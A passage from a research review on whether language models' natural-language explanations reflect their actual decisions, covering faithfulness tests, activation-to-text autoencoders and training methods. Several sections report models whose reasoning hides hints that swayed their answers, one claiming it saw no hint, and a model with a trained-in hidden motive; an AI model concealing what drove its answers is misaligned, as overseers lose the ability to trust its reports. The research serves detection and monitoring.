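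Part of the loss occurs in the first model, which has to justify an answer without being given one. It must in effect choose the answer itself, yet its training data contain explanations without labels. When it chooses wrongly, the second model receives an explanation for the wrong answer and can't check it against the question. e-SNLI has a large training set and only three labels, so the first model can learn what an explanation for each label looks like. This is harder on CoS-E, which has fewer than 10,000 training examples and different possible answers for every question.

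The second model also lacks information it needs, because it doesn't see the question. One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". A reader who hasn't seen the question could reasonably choose "tasty". When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the second model the question along with the human explanation, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% with three options and from 68.6% to 80.8% with five. On e-SNLI it rose by only one point, probably because the annotators were told to write self-contained explanations.

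The design works better for highlights because a highlight from a film review is part of the evidence, so a classifier that reads only the highlight does the same task with less text. The hamburger explanation instead adds a fact that the question leaves out, and its author wrote it for someone who had already read the question.

The comparison in the table has a flaw, however, because it rewards explanations that repeat the answer. For the hamburger question, the joint model answered "have fun" and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". A model could easily match that sentence to the right option, even though the sentence gives no reason for the answer. The joint model writes its explanation after the answer, so it can repeat the answer more easily than the pipeline can, which may account for some of its advantage.

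A second measure compared the accuracy of a model that read both the input and the explanation with that of a model that read only the input. Human explanations raised accuracy by 7.8 points on e-SNLI and by 21.3 and 19.1 points on the two versions of CoS-E. Explanations from the joint model lowered it by 0.9, 6.2 and 6.1 points, and those from the pipeline lowered it by 1.6, 12.1 and 12.8. The model that read the explanations had been trained only on human ones, which nearly always support the correct answer, so nothing in its training would have taught it to ignore a bad one.

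Other researchers have tried to fix problems with the pipeline. Kumar and Talukdar generated a separate explanation for every possible label and had the second model choose among the labels. This removes the need to guess a label first, but it suits tasks with a few fixed labels better than CommonsenseQA. Latcinnik and Berant let the second model read the question as well, and limited its complexity to make it more likely to depend on the explanation.

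### Testing whether labels and explanations are linked

Joint models are simpler and more accurate, so Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests of whether a joint model's label and explanation depend on each other. If separate parts of the network produced them, the explanation could not be faithful.

In the first test, they added random noise to the vectors that represent the input words and gradually increased its variance. If the label changed while the explanation stayed good, or the explanation got worse while the label stayed the same, that would suggest separate mechanisms. For the hamburger question, the model kept the right answer and a suitable explanation, though with different wording, up to a variance of 15. At 20 it produced fragments of the question and "a hamburger is a hamburger". The whole dataset showed the same pattern. With three answer options, label accuracy fell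 most steeply between 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. Results on the other two datasets were similar.

This is weak evidence of a link. The noise enters at the start of the network, and labels and explanations both depend on the same encoder, the part that reads the input. At a variance of 20, the model could barely write English. Two unrelated mechanisms that relied on the same encoder would probably have failed at about the same noise level.

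The second test was whether the same input words matter for both the label and the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues calculated gradient scores for each input word's influence on the label and, separately, on the explanation. They masked the top-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% of words, retrained the model so that masked text was no longer unfamiliar, and compared the results with those of random masking.

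Masking the words that mattered most for the explanation reduced label accuracy more than random masking did, but less than masking the words that mattered most for the label. Masking the words that mattered for the label also damaged the explanations more than random masking did. Both effects appeared on all three datasets.

These results rule out a model that chooses its label from one part of the text and writes its explanation from an entirely different part. But "hamburger" and "friends" would matter for almost any task involving that question. A model could use both words for its answer and its explanation, and the explanation could still misdescribe how it chose the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe passing the tests as necessary for faithfulness but not proof of it. Later researchers developed more direct tests, such as changing the input in a known way and checking whether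 the explanation mentions the change.

### Learning to explain from a few examples

Few tasks have anything like the half a million explanations in e-SNLI. Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, therefore studied how well models can learn to explain from only 48 examples. Their benchmark, FEB, combines four existing datasets:

- e-SNLI
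- ECQA, a later set of explanations for commonsense questions
- ComVE, where the task is to pick the more nonsensical of two sentences
- SBIC, where the task is to decide whether a post is offensive

Results from so few examples can depend heavily on which ones the researchers pick, so Marasović and colleagues repeated each experiment with 60 random selections, each time testing on 350 other items. They fine-tuned T5 and UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with extra training in question answering. Unlike few-shot prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. They also tested GPT-3, a much larger model.

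The wording of the input had a large effect on accuracy. The best general format turned each task into a short question starting with "what is", and the model had to reply with an answer, the word "because" and an explanation. On e-SNLI, the base-size UnifiedQA scored 40.7% when the two sentences had no tags. Adding the tags "premise:" and "hypothesis:" raised this to 75.0%, but also listing the possible answers lowered it to 69.3%. On ComVE, tags raised accuracy from 50.6%, about chance level, to 67.3%.

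Marasović and colleagues scored the explanations automatically with BERTScore, which measures how similar in meaning a text is to a reference, here the human explanation. An explanation scored zero if the answer was wrong. These scores provide very little information about the explanations themselves. On e-SNLI, they were about 90% of the accuracy for every format, whether accuracy was 41% or 75%. Better formats gave the model more correct answers, but the scores of the explanations for correct answers hardly changed.

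Human annotators therefore also judged the explanations. For each model and task, three annotators read 360 explanations of correct answers and rated whether each one justified the answer. They answered "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no", scored as 100, 67, 33 and 0. Across the four datasets, GPT-3 averaged 50.6 and the largest UnifiedQA, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 43.4. Human explanations averaged about 76. Increasing UnifiedQA from the base size to 3 billion parameters added between 6 and 25 points, depending on the dataset.

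These averages cover only items the model answered correctly, so they overstate how often a user would get a correct answer with a good explanation. The datasets also differ in how much writing they require. In SBIC, Marasović and colleagues gave every inoffensive post the same explanation, "This post does not imply anything offensive", which a model can learn as a fixed phrase.

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe et al., 2022) prompted GPT-3 to write explanations, using a few solved examples from CommonsenseQA and natural language inference. Crowdworkers compared these explanations side by side with those in the existing datasets and often preferred GPT-3's.

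This seems to conflict with the FEB ratings, where people's explanations were rated much higher than the models'. One likely reason is the quality of the examples. The 2022 study found that GPT-3 wrote better explanations when the researchers wrote better ones for the prompt, whereas FEB took its examples from the datasets. The comparisons also covered different datasets, and the explanations in CoS-E, which FEB left out as too noisy, are easy to improve on.

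The crowdworkers found that GPT-3's explanations were usually grammatical and factually correct, but less good at adding new information and supporting the answer. The researchers therefore had GPT-3 write several explanations for each item and collected yes-or-no judgments of whether each was acceptable. They trained a second model on these judgments, and it consistently picked out explanations that people accepted.

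In this study, the researchers gave GPT-3 the correct answers and asked it to explain them, so that raters would not have to judge arguments for wrong answers. The results show that a model can write convincing reasons for an answer it was given, so they concern the plausibility of its explanations, not their faithfulness.

### The quality of human-written explanations

People may prefer a model's explanations to those in a dataset because the dataset's explanations are poor. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Jiao Sun and colleagues, 2022) examined whether explanations of commonsense questions give readers background knowledge that helps them understand the answer. Over 88% of the explanations in CoS-E did not, while those in ECQA, which covers the same kind of question, generally did. ECQA also includes reasons against the wrong options, but FEB used only the reasons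 for the correct one.

Most CoS-E explanations add no background knowledge, yet they raised T5's accuracy by about 20 points, far more than e-SNLI explanations did. Some of the difference arises because T5 already scored 91% on e-SNLI without explanations and had little room to improve. The rest probably comes from explanations that give away the answer. Jiao Sun and colleagues found enough of these to control for them in their training experiments. An explanation that restates the correct option helps a model score well and teaches it to write similar ones.

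Human ratings don't solve this problem either. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (2022), Kunz and colleagues compared a joint model with a model trained only to write explanations. The explanation-only model scored higher for validity, factual correctness and similarity to human explanations, but its explanations were no more useful to a classifier predicting the answer. The joint model made up more information, which lowered its ratings, but Kunz and colleagues suggest that some of this information gave the classifier useful context.

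Kunz and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on human explanations came to rely on them, and then did badly on commonsense questions when the explanations came from a model. Further training on generated explanations taught the classifiers to tell reliable from unreliable information. This supports the earlier suspicion that T5's accuracy fell with generated explanations partly because of how T5 was trained, and not only because of the quality of the explanations. An explanation's usefulness to one classifier is therefore not a neutral measure of its quality.

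### Text generated from internal activity

In all the methods so far, a model learns to write explanations from examples that people or other models wrote. Another approach starts from the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each piece of text it reads or writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn one activation into a few short paragraphs. The researchers work at Anthropic and applied the method mainly to Claude Opus 4.6, one of the company's own models.

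A natural language autoencoder uses two copies of the model under study, called the target. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

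$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The idea is that if another model can rebuild the activation from a description, the description must contain much of the information in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation exactly.

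Training from scratch fails because a model that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense about it. The researchers start instead with snippets of ordinary text. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each snippet and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This training brings the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

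The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The verbalizer writes descriptions and earns a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. By the end, the fraction of variance explained is between 0.6 and 0.8. The main difference from training on human explanations is that this stage provides no correct descriptions and does not reward the verbalizer for being convincing. However, the descriptions keep the style of the initial lists, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the lists introduce unknown biases.

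The two copies could in principle develop a private code that people would misread. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The reconstructions were only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

In one example, Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. To test whether this information affected the rhyme, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the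 model's real activation. With a strong enough change, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were garbled. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

A description can also add information that the model's own words leave out. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before calling the tool and then used that answer. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence the output, supported this account.

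The descriptions also contain false statements. The one for the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighboring positions were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout reinforcement learning, even as the reconstructions improved. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to check individual sentences.

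Readers can check the prompt to catch an invented quotation, but not an invented claim about the model's internal reasoning. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. It also describes only one layer at one position in the text, while an answer usually depends on many layers and positions. For these reasons, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then test in other ways.

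Anthropic's shorter account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes a test in which an AI agent had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The agent had no access to the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the method's descriptions and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other tools for examining the model's activations. Because the verbalizer writes hundreds of words or word pieces for each activation, describing every position becomes impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 word pieces.

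In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trains a model to write example texts that produce an activation similar to the one under study. This output is easier to check, because anyone with access to the target model can run it on a text and measure the similarity directly. The examples matched new activations better than text from a natural language autoencoder did, and were about as good at identifying concepts that researchers had added to the target model's activations. However, the examples don't explain the activation, so readers have to work out what the texts have in common, much as they have to work out why a highlighted word matters.

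Demand for tools that translate a model's internal activity into text is growing because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. In December 2026, Lindsey judged that such translation was proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on these tools but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

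## Testing whether a free-form explanation reflects the model's decision

Researchers test a highlight by deleting the marked words from the input and measuring how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. A free-form explanation doesn't specify which input words to delete. For example, in "the woman may not be his grandmother", the words "woman" and "grandmother" come from the input, but the reason is expressed by "may not be", which isn't in the input. Deleting the two nouns would show only whether the model's answer depends on them. If an explanation relies on outside knowledge, the input may contain no matching words.

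In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) came closest to applying the tests for highlights to free-form explanations. They adapted sufficiency, the test that gives a model only the highlight, by turning the explanation into a new input. If the stated reasons led to the model's answer, they should lead to the same answer on their own. Most e-SNLI explanations follow a few fixed patterns, such as "X is the same as Y", so a program can use X and Y as a new premise and hypothesis. In one case, a model labeled a pair neutral because "people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". When the researchers gave it "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, it answered entailment and explained that one sentence rephrased the other.

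The test found such contradictions in 8% to 10% of e-SNLI items, although the program could build a new input for fewer than half of them. On ComVE, where the model picks the more nonsensical of two sentences, the test replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation and found contradictions in 23% to 40% of items. One model justified its choice with "Lawyers do not treat people", then picked that sentence as the nonsensical one. The researchers couldn't write such rules for CoS-E, and most everyday explanations are even less regular. Other tests therefore change the input in a controlled way and check whether the explanation reflects the change.

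### Inserting a word that changes the answer

In Atanasova and colleagues' other test, the model answers and explains an item, and the researchers then insert a word or short phrase and run it again. If the answer changes, the insertion made a difference, so the new explanation should mention it. Let $W$ be the set of inserted words, $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{y}'$ the answers before and after, and $\hat{e}'$ the new explanation. The explanation fails if

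$$\hat{y}' \neq \hat{y} \quad \text{and} \quad W \cap \hat{e}' = \emptyset$$

In an e-SNLI example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument in a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered neutral and gave the explanation "Not all men are tall". When the hypothesis was changed to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answered contradiction, which is correct because the suit in the premise is black, but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person". This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue". It is also false, but a true explanation that left out the color would have failed too.

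Atanasova and colleagues tested T5 models trained to explain their answers. They trained a model to propose insertions, with four candidates at each of four positions per item, and also inserted random adjectives and adverbs. The table combines results from both methods and gives the range over four ways of training the explaining models.

| Dataset | Items whose answer changed | Of these, explanation left out the insertion | Failures among all items |
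|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The figures in the last column don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful in normal use, because trying more insertions per item would raise them. No training method was consistently better than the others, including those in which the model wrote the explanation without first being given an answer.

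Some failures are hard to interpret. A model correctly found a contradiction between "Two women having drinks at the bar" and "Three women are at a bar". When Atanasova and colleagues inserted "together" after "are", the model switched to entailment and explained that "Two women are three women". "Together" is hardly a reason for that answer, and it may have worked indirectly by changing how the model processed the rest of the sentence. They acknowledge this possibility and expect it to be rare, but they didn't measure it.

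Random insertions can also produce strange text, such as "a semi-formal drummer". *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used a GPT model to write more natural insertions, 20 for each item.

### Measuring the change in probability

A model could pass the insertion test every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, therefore argue that a faithful explanation should also leave out words that had little effect. They also point out that the test counts only changes of answer, so it can treat an insertion that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% as decisive but give no weight to one that moves it from 1% to 49%.

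Their version measures the total shift in the probabilities of all labels. If $P(y)$ is the probability of label $y$ before the insertion and $P'(y)$ the probability after it, the shift is

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - P'(y)|$$

The shift in label probabilities is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other labels. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise has three people in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. Llama 2 70B gave probabilities of 0.1% for entailment, 75.0% for neutral and 23.6% for contradiction. After the researchers changed "four horses" to "four joyous horses", the probabilities were 0.1%, 4.9% and 94.4%. The shift is half of 0 + 70.1 + 70.8 percentage points, or about 0.70. The new explanation was that the horses "are joyous, so they are not scrawny". The reasoning is poor, but the explanation mentions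 the word that changed the answer.

Here are six of the e-SNLI insertions that Siegel and colleagues show for this model:

| Inserted word | Shift | In the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| takeout (person) | 0.92 | yes |
| joyous (horses) | 0.70 | yes |
| gloriously (playing) | 0.21 | yes |
| corrupt (father) | 0.07 | no |
| badly (eats) | 0.02 | yes |
| shaky (man) | 0.02 | no |

The answer changed only for "takeout" and "joyous", so the other four words would not count in the original test. The new score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word, counted as 1 or 0. For these six words it is 0.55. Without "badly", which the explanation mentioned even though the word had almost no effect, it would be 0.77. Six items are too few to judge the model, but they show how mentioning a word with little effect lowers the score.

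Siegel and colleagues applied both tests to Llama 2 models prompted with 20 solved examples. When the 70B model answered before explaining, it failed the original test on 29% of the e-SNLI items whose answer changed and on 24% of those in ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. The ECQA explanations were therefore more faithful by the original test, but less faithful by the correlation, which was 0.08 for ECQA and 0.41 for e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not the words mattered.

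Writing the explanation before the answer didn't reliably improve the score. All three sizes of Llama 2 had higher correlations on e-SNLI when they explained after answering, but on ComVE the correlations were higher when they explained first. The solved examples in the prompt may affect the score as much as the model does, because the models imitate the explanations in them. The test also doesn't measure what an explanation says about a word, so a nonsensical sentence passes if it contains the right word.

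### Adding a hint

Users would have more reason to mind if a model followed someone's suggestion and presented the answer as its own reasoning than if an explanation left out the word "joyous". In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested chain-of-thought reasoning for this by adding cues, such as a suggested answer or solved examples in which the correct option was always (A). The reasoning fails the test if the cue changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention the cue.

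*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates the test with the question of whether 3! equals (A) 3 or (B) 6. Without a cue, the model multiplies 1 × 2 × 3 and chooses 6. When the prompt suggests (A), it writes "3! = 3" and chooses (A). A reader of the second answer would probably assume the model was bad at arithmetic. Turpin and colleagues found that models' reasoning often didn't mention such cues, even when the cues had changed the answer.

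In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that reasoning models, which learn to write long reasoning before they answer, mention cues significantly more often than other models, even after allowing for false positives. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) is less reassuring. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which reasoning models used hints in a question while writing that they saw none.

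*Lie to Me* (2026) reports how often newer models' reasoning was faithful about a hint, counting only cases in which the hint influenced the answer. A Sonnet model judged faithfulness. Averaged over five kinds of hint, the rate was 67% for DeepSeek-R1, and the models ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 75% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate varied at least as much by kind of hint. On average, it was 34% for pressure to be consistent, 74% for hints involving a grader, and 73% for hints labeled unethical. Qwen3.5-27B scored 96% on grader hints but 24% on sycophancy hints, which exploit a tendency to agree with the user. A single rate for a model therefore depends heavily on which hints the researchers chose.

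A model that never responds to hints can get a perfect score. In Parcalabescu and Frank's experiments, GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, passed the hint test on 100% of e-SNLI items because adding a hint didn't change its answers. They also question whether a model recognizes every cue that affects it. If it doesn't, we can't expect its reasoning to mention the cue. The reasoning would still mislead readers about what decided the answer, but this wouldn't be evidence of concealment.

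### Comparing the words behind the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP, the attribution method described earlier, to score how much each input word contributed to the answer and, separately, to the explanation. If the model used the input in the same way for both, the two sets of scores should be similar. This measure doesn't require inserting anything into the input.

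The calculation starts with the SHAP scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_N$ for one word of output. To make different outputs comparable, it divides each score by the sum of their absolute values:

$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

The method repeats this for each word of the explanation and averages each input word's scores. It then takes the cosine similarity between the scores for the answer and the averaged scores for the explanation. The similarity is 1 if the two sets of scores have the same proportions and −1 if they are exact opposites.

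In a made-up example, the scores for "woman", "toddler" and "grandmother" are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 for the answer to the grandmother pair. If the scores for the explanation are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the similarity is 0.98. If the explanation depends mostly on "woman", with scores of 0.7, 0.2 and −0.1, the similarity is only 0.17. A low similarity means the model relied on different words to explain the answer than to choose it.

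A high value is weaker evidence because an explanation can depend on the right words and still misdescribe their effect. The test by Wiegreffe and colleagues that compared important words has the same limitation. CC-SHAP does not require anyone to judge whether an explanation mentions a cue, and its scores barely change when a model rewords its explanation. However, it takes about four minutes per item and requires access to the model's output probabilities.

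On e-SNLI, explanations written after the answer scored low. Three base models, trained only to continue text, scored between −0.11 and −0.08. Their chat versions, trained further to follow instructions, scored between 0.13 and 0.18. Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models in all and found no relation between model size and score.

Another approach compares explanations with words that are important to a different model's predictions. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, used simple classifiers to find words that support or contradict each label. When DeepSeek-R1's answer was correct, its explanation mentioned more of the supporting words and fewer of the contradicting ones. But the classifiers may rely on words that DeepSeek-R1 doesn't need. Removing the supporting words from news articles lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to 84.8%, only slightly below the 85.4%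 it reached after random words were removed. Patil therefore doesn't present the overlap as a direct measure of faithfulness.

### Self-consistency and missing reasons

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests, including their own, measures faithfulness. A faithful explanation has to describe the process inside the model, but the tests only compare the model's outputs with each other, so Parcalabescu and Frank call what they measure self-consistency. In principle, a model could use separate parameters to produce its answers and explanations and still give consistent outputs. They therefore regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

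Their comparison of CC-SHAP with eight earlier tests, all run on the same models and data, strengthens the objection. On e-SNLI, the base version of Llama 2 7B passed the word-insertion test on 65% of items and the hint test on 1%. Some difference is expected, because the word-insertion test examines explanations written after the answer and the hint test examines chain of thought. But each figure on its own would give a very different impression of the model.

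Siegel and colleagues still prefer to call these faithfulness tests. They reply that if changing a word changes the model's probabilities, then how the model reached its answer depended on that word in that context. Researchers can check the explanation against this fact without looking inside the model. They add that a test based on internals isn't automatically more reliable. One method tried to detect from activations when a model gave an answer it "knew" was untrue, but later work found that it often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

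The reply works better for failures than for passes. If the word "blue" changes the answer and the explanation mentions only height, the explanation has omitted something the answer depended on, regardless of the model's internals. If the explanation does mention "blue", it may still describe the word's role incorrectly. A pass rate is therefore evidence about which causes an explanation names, but much weaker evidence about the steps between those causes and the answer.

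A failed test doesn't show that the stated reasons are false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning which leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Atanasova and colleagues accept that the same may be true of an explanation that leaves out an inserted word. In one of their CoS-E examples, changing "Where can books be read?" to "Where outside can books be read?" changed the model's answer from "table" to "backpack". The model explained that "books are usually stored in backpacks". The word "outside" may have led the model to consider backpacks, and the fact that books are stored in them may then have helped produce the answer.

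How much the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The fact about backpacks was just as true before the insertion, when the model chose "table", so it can't explain why the answer changed. A reader checking whether a model follows its users' suggestions needs to know why it changed. But an explanation that fails the test may still help a reader who wants to know which facts the model relied on.

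### Whether gains on one test carry over to others

With chain of thought, researchers can change the reasoning before the model answers. Lanham and colleagues proposed four changes in 2023: cutting the reasoning short, adding a mistake to it, replacing it with filler such as dots, and paraphrasing its beginning. If the answer depends on the reasoning, the first three should change the answer or make the model less confident in it, while paraphrasing should leave the answer the same.

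These tests measure whether the model needs the text, not whether the text is accurate. A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may give the same answer after researchers replace its reasoning with dots, even if the reasoning correctly described how it reached that answer. Siegel and colleagues note that this may happen on more tasks as models become more capable. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor for misbehavior, and that monitoring chains of thought works better than monitoring actions alone.

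Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026; also a chapter of Sun's thesis), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, asked whether a model that improves on one faithfulness test also improves on others. In their method, FaithMATE, a model writes several chains of thought for each question, and the researchers score them with one test. They then train the model on either the best-scoring chain alone or the contrast between the best and the worst, and score the trained model on all the tests.

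Sun and colleagues used Lanham and colleagues' four tests, CC-SHAP and a sixth test, which changes the model's weights to make it unlearn the knowledge in one reasoning step. If the model's answer then changes, it presumably relied on that knowledge. They left out hint tests because the results depend too much on how researchers decide whether an explanation acknowledges the hint. They tested Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about school science (OpenBookQA) and logic (LogiQA).

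Training models on one of Lanham and colleagues' four tests improved their scores on another in 45 of 72 comparisons for science and 51 of 72 for logic. About half the scores would rise by chance even if training had no real effect on the other tests, so the transfer is modest. However, training models to react to an added mistake worsened their paraphrasing scores in 8 of 12 cases, probably because models score well on paraphrasing when their answers stay the same, but on the other three tests when their answers change.

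Transfer to and from the unlearning test was more common. Training on one of the four text-based tests improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and training on unlearning improved the scores on the other tests in 47 of 55 (85%). Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the more dependable training target. Because the two success rates are so close, the evidence for this is mainly the size of the gains. On logic questions, for example, training on filler text raised the unlearning score 79% as much as training on unlearning itself did, but training on shortened reasoning raised it only 23% as much.

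Training on contrasts improved scores by an average of 0.020, and training on the best chains alone improved them by 0.013. These gains are small for scores that mostly run from −1 to 1. Combining two separately trained models helped more. For Llama on science questions, it raised the shortened-reasoning score from 0.12 to 0.38 and the filler score from 0.15 to 0.38, but it worsened the paraphrasing score. Sun and colleagues don't claim that any of the six tests is valid, since nobody has a correct account of a model's reasoning to compare them with. Their results suggest that a method that improves one score shouldn't be described as making a model's explanations more faithful in general.

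### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Training a model to give faithful explanations requires examples of them, and human-written explanations are unsuitable because they describe people's reasons rather than the model's. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) obtained examples from the model's own behavior by using occlusion to find the word that mattered most to its answer, which might be "hate" in "I hate waking up early".

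They used that word to build three kinds of explanation. The model could name the word, repeat the sentence with the word blanked out, or replace the word to reverse the answer, as in "I love waking up early". The first is a one-word highlight, and none of the three is fully free-form. An explanation counts as faithful if removing or replacing the word, as the explanation indicates, changes the model's answer.

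Doi and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, a Llama 2 model that follows instructions. Each training run mixed about 50,000 such explanations, for short social media posts, sentence pairs or news topics, with 10,000 ordinary instruction examples. Scores rose in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. For the larger model on social media posts, the share of faithful explanations went from 14% to 26% for naming the word and from 30% to 60% for replacing it. Training on correct labels instead of explanations brought little or no improvement.

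The low scores for naming a word are not far below the highest achievable. Doi and colleagues tested the constructed explanations for the larger model. These explanations name the most influential word by design, yet only 30% passed, as there is often no single word whose removal changes the answer.

Training in one style also helped with the others. A model trained to name words in social media posts got better at blanking them out and replacing them, although it had never practiced either. Transfer to other tasks was weaker and reliable only for naming words. The model trained on posts gained 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4 on news topics. Doi and colleagues didn't test whether the training improves explanations written in full sentences.

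In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on full-sentence explanations. They inserted either a random word or a biased hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into questions and recorded whether the answer changed. The model then explained its answer and was rewarded for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer, and for omitting it if it hadn't. The training questions came from e-SNLI and Social-IQA, a set of questions about social situations. The insertion had changed the answer in half of them, so always mentioning it would earn no more than never mentioning it.

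The researchers first used ordinary fine-tuning to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For random words, the correlation between these replies and the truth rose from −0.01 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. Although the models had become better at detecting the influence, they still failed to mention the insertions when explaining their answers, and often wrote that the word had no effect.

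Reinforcement learning raised the correlation between influence and mention to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen on random words. For hints, Cheah and colleagues report 0.66 and 0.61, but they give the same figures, to three decimal places, for the yes-or-no task, so one pair may be an error. They also report that the improvement carried over to two datasets the models hadn't trained on. Transfer between kinds of insertion was poor. Llama scored 0.18 on hints after training only on random words, but training it on hints didn't help with random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

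The trained models might have learned to copy large parts of the question to be sure of mentioning the inserted word. Cheah and colleagues found no sign of this, though explanations became shorter, especially those that didn't mention the insertion. A more serious problem is that they recorded only once, before training, which insertions mattered. Training may change which insertions affect a model's answers, so some of the reward was probably based on outdated records. Part of the gain could therefore come from changes in the models' answers rather than more faithful explanations, but the researchers didn't measure how much the answers had changed.

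## Predicting a model's behavior from each kind of explanation

Simulatability gives highlights and free-form explanations a score on the same scale. It measures how much an explanation helps an observer, either a person or another model, to predict a model's answers. In the version that most recent studies use, the observer reads a question and the model's answer, then predicts the same model's answer to a related question. It predicts once without the explanation of the first answer and once with it. The simulatability gain is the difference in accuracy:

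$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose a model labels the grandmother pair neutral and explains that the woman may not be the toddler's grandmother. An observer would expect the model to label "The toddler is near his aunt" neutral too. If the model labels it a contradiction instead, the explanation has misled the observer. A highlight on "grandmother" could help the observer make the same prediction, but the observer would have to guess why the word mattered.

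### Explanations that give the answer away

An explanation can also help by containing the answer, as the joint model's "having fun" explanation of the hamburger question did. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied this with T5 models that wrote explanations for e-SNLI and CoS-E. The observer, another T5 model, predicted the answer to the same question that the explanation was about.

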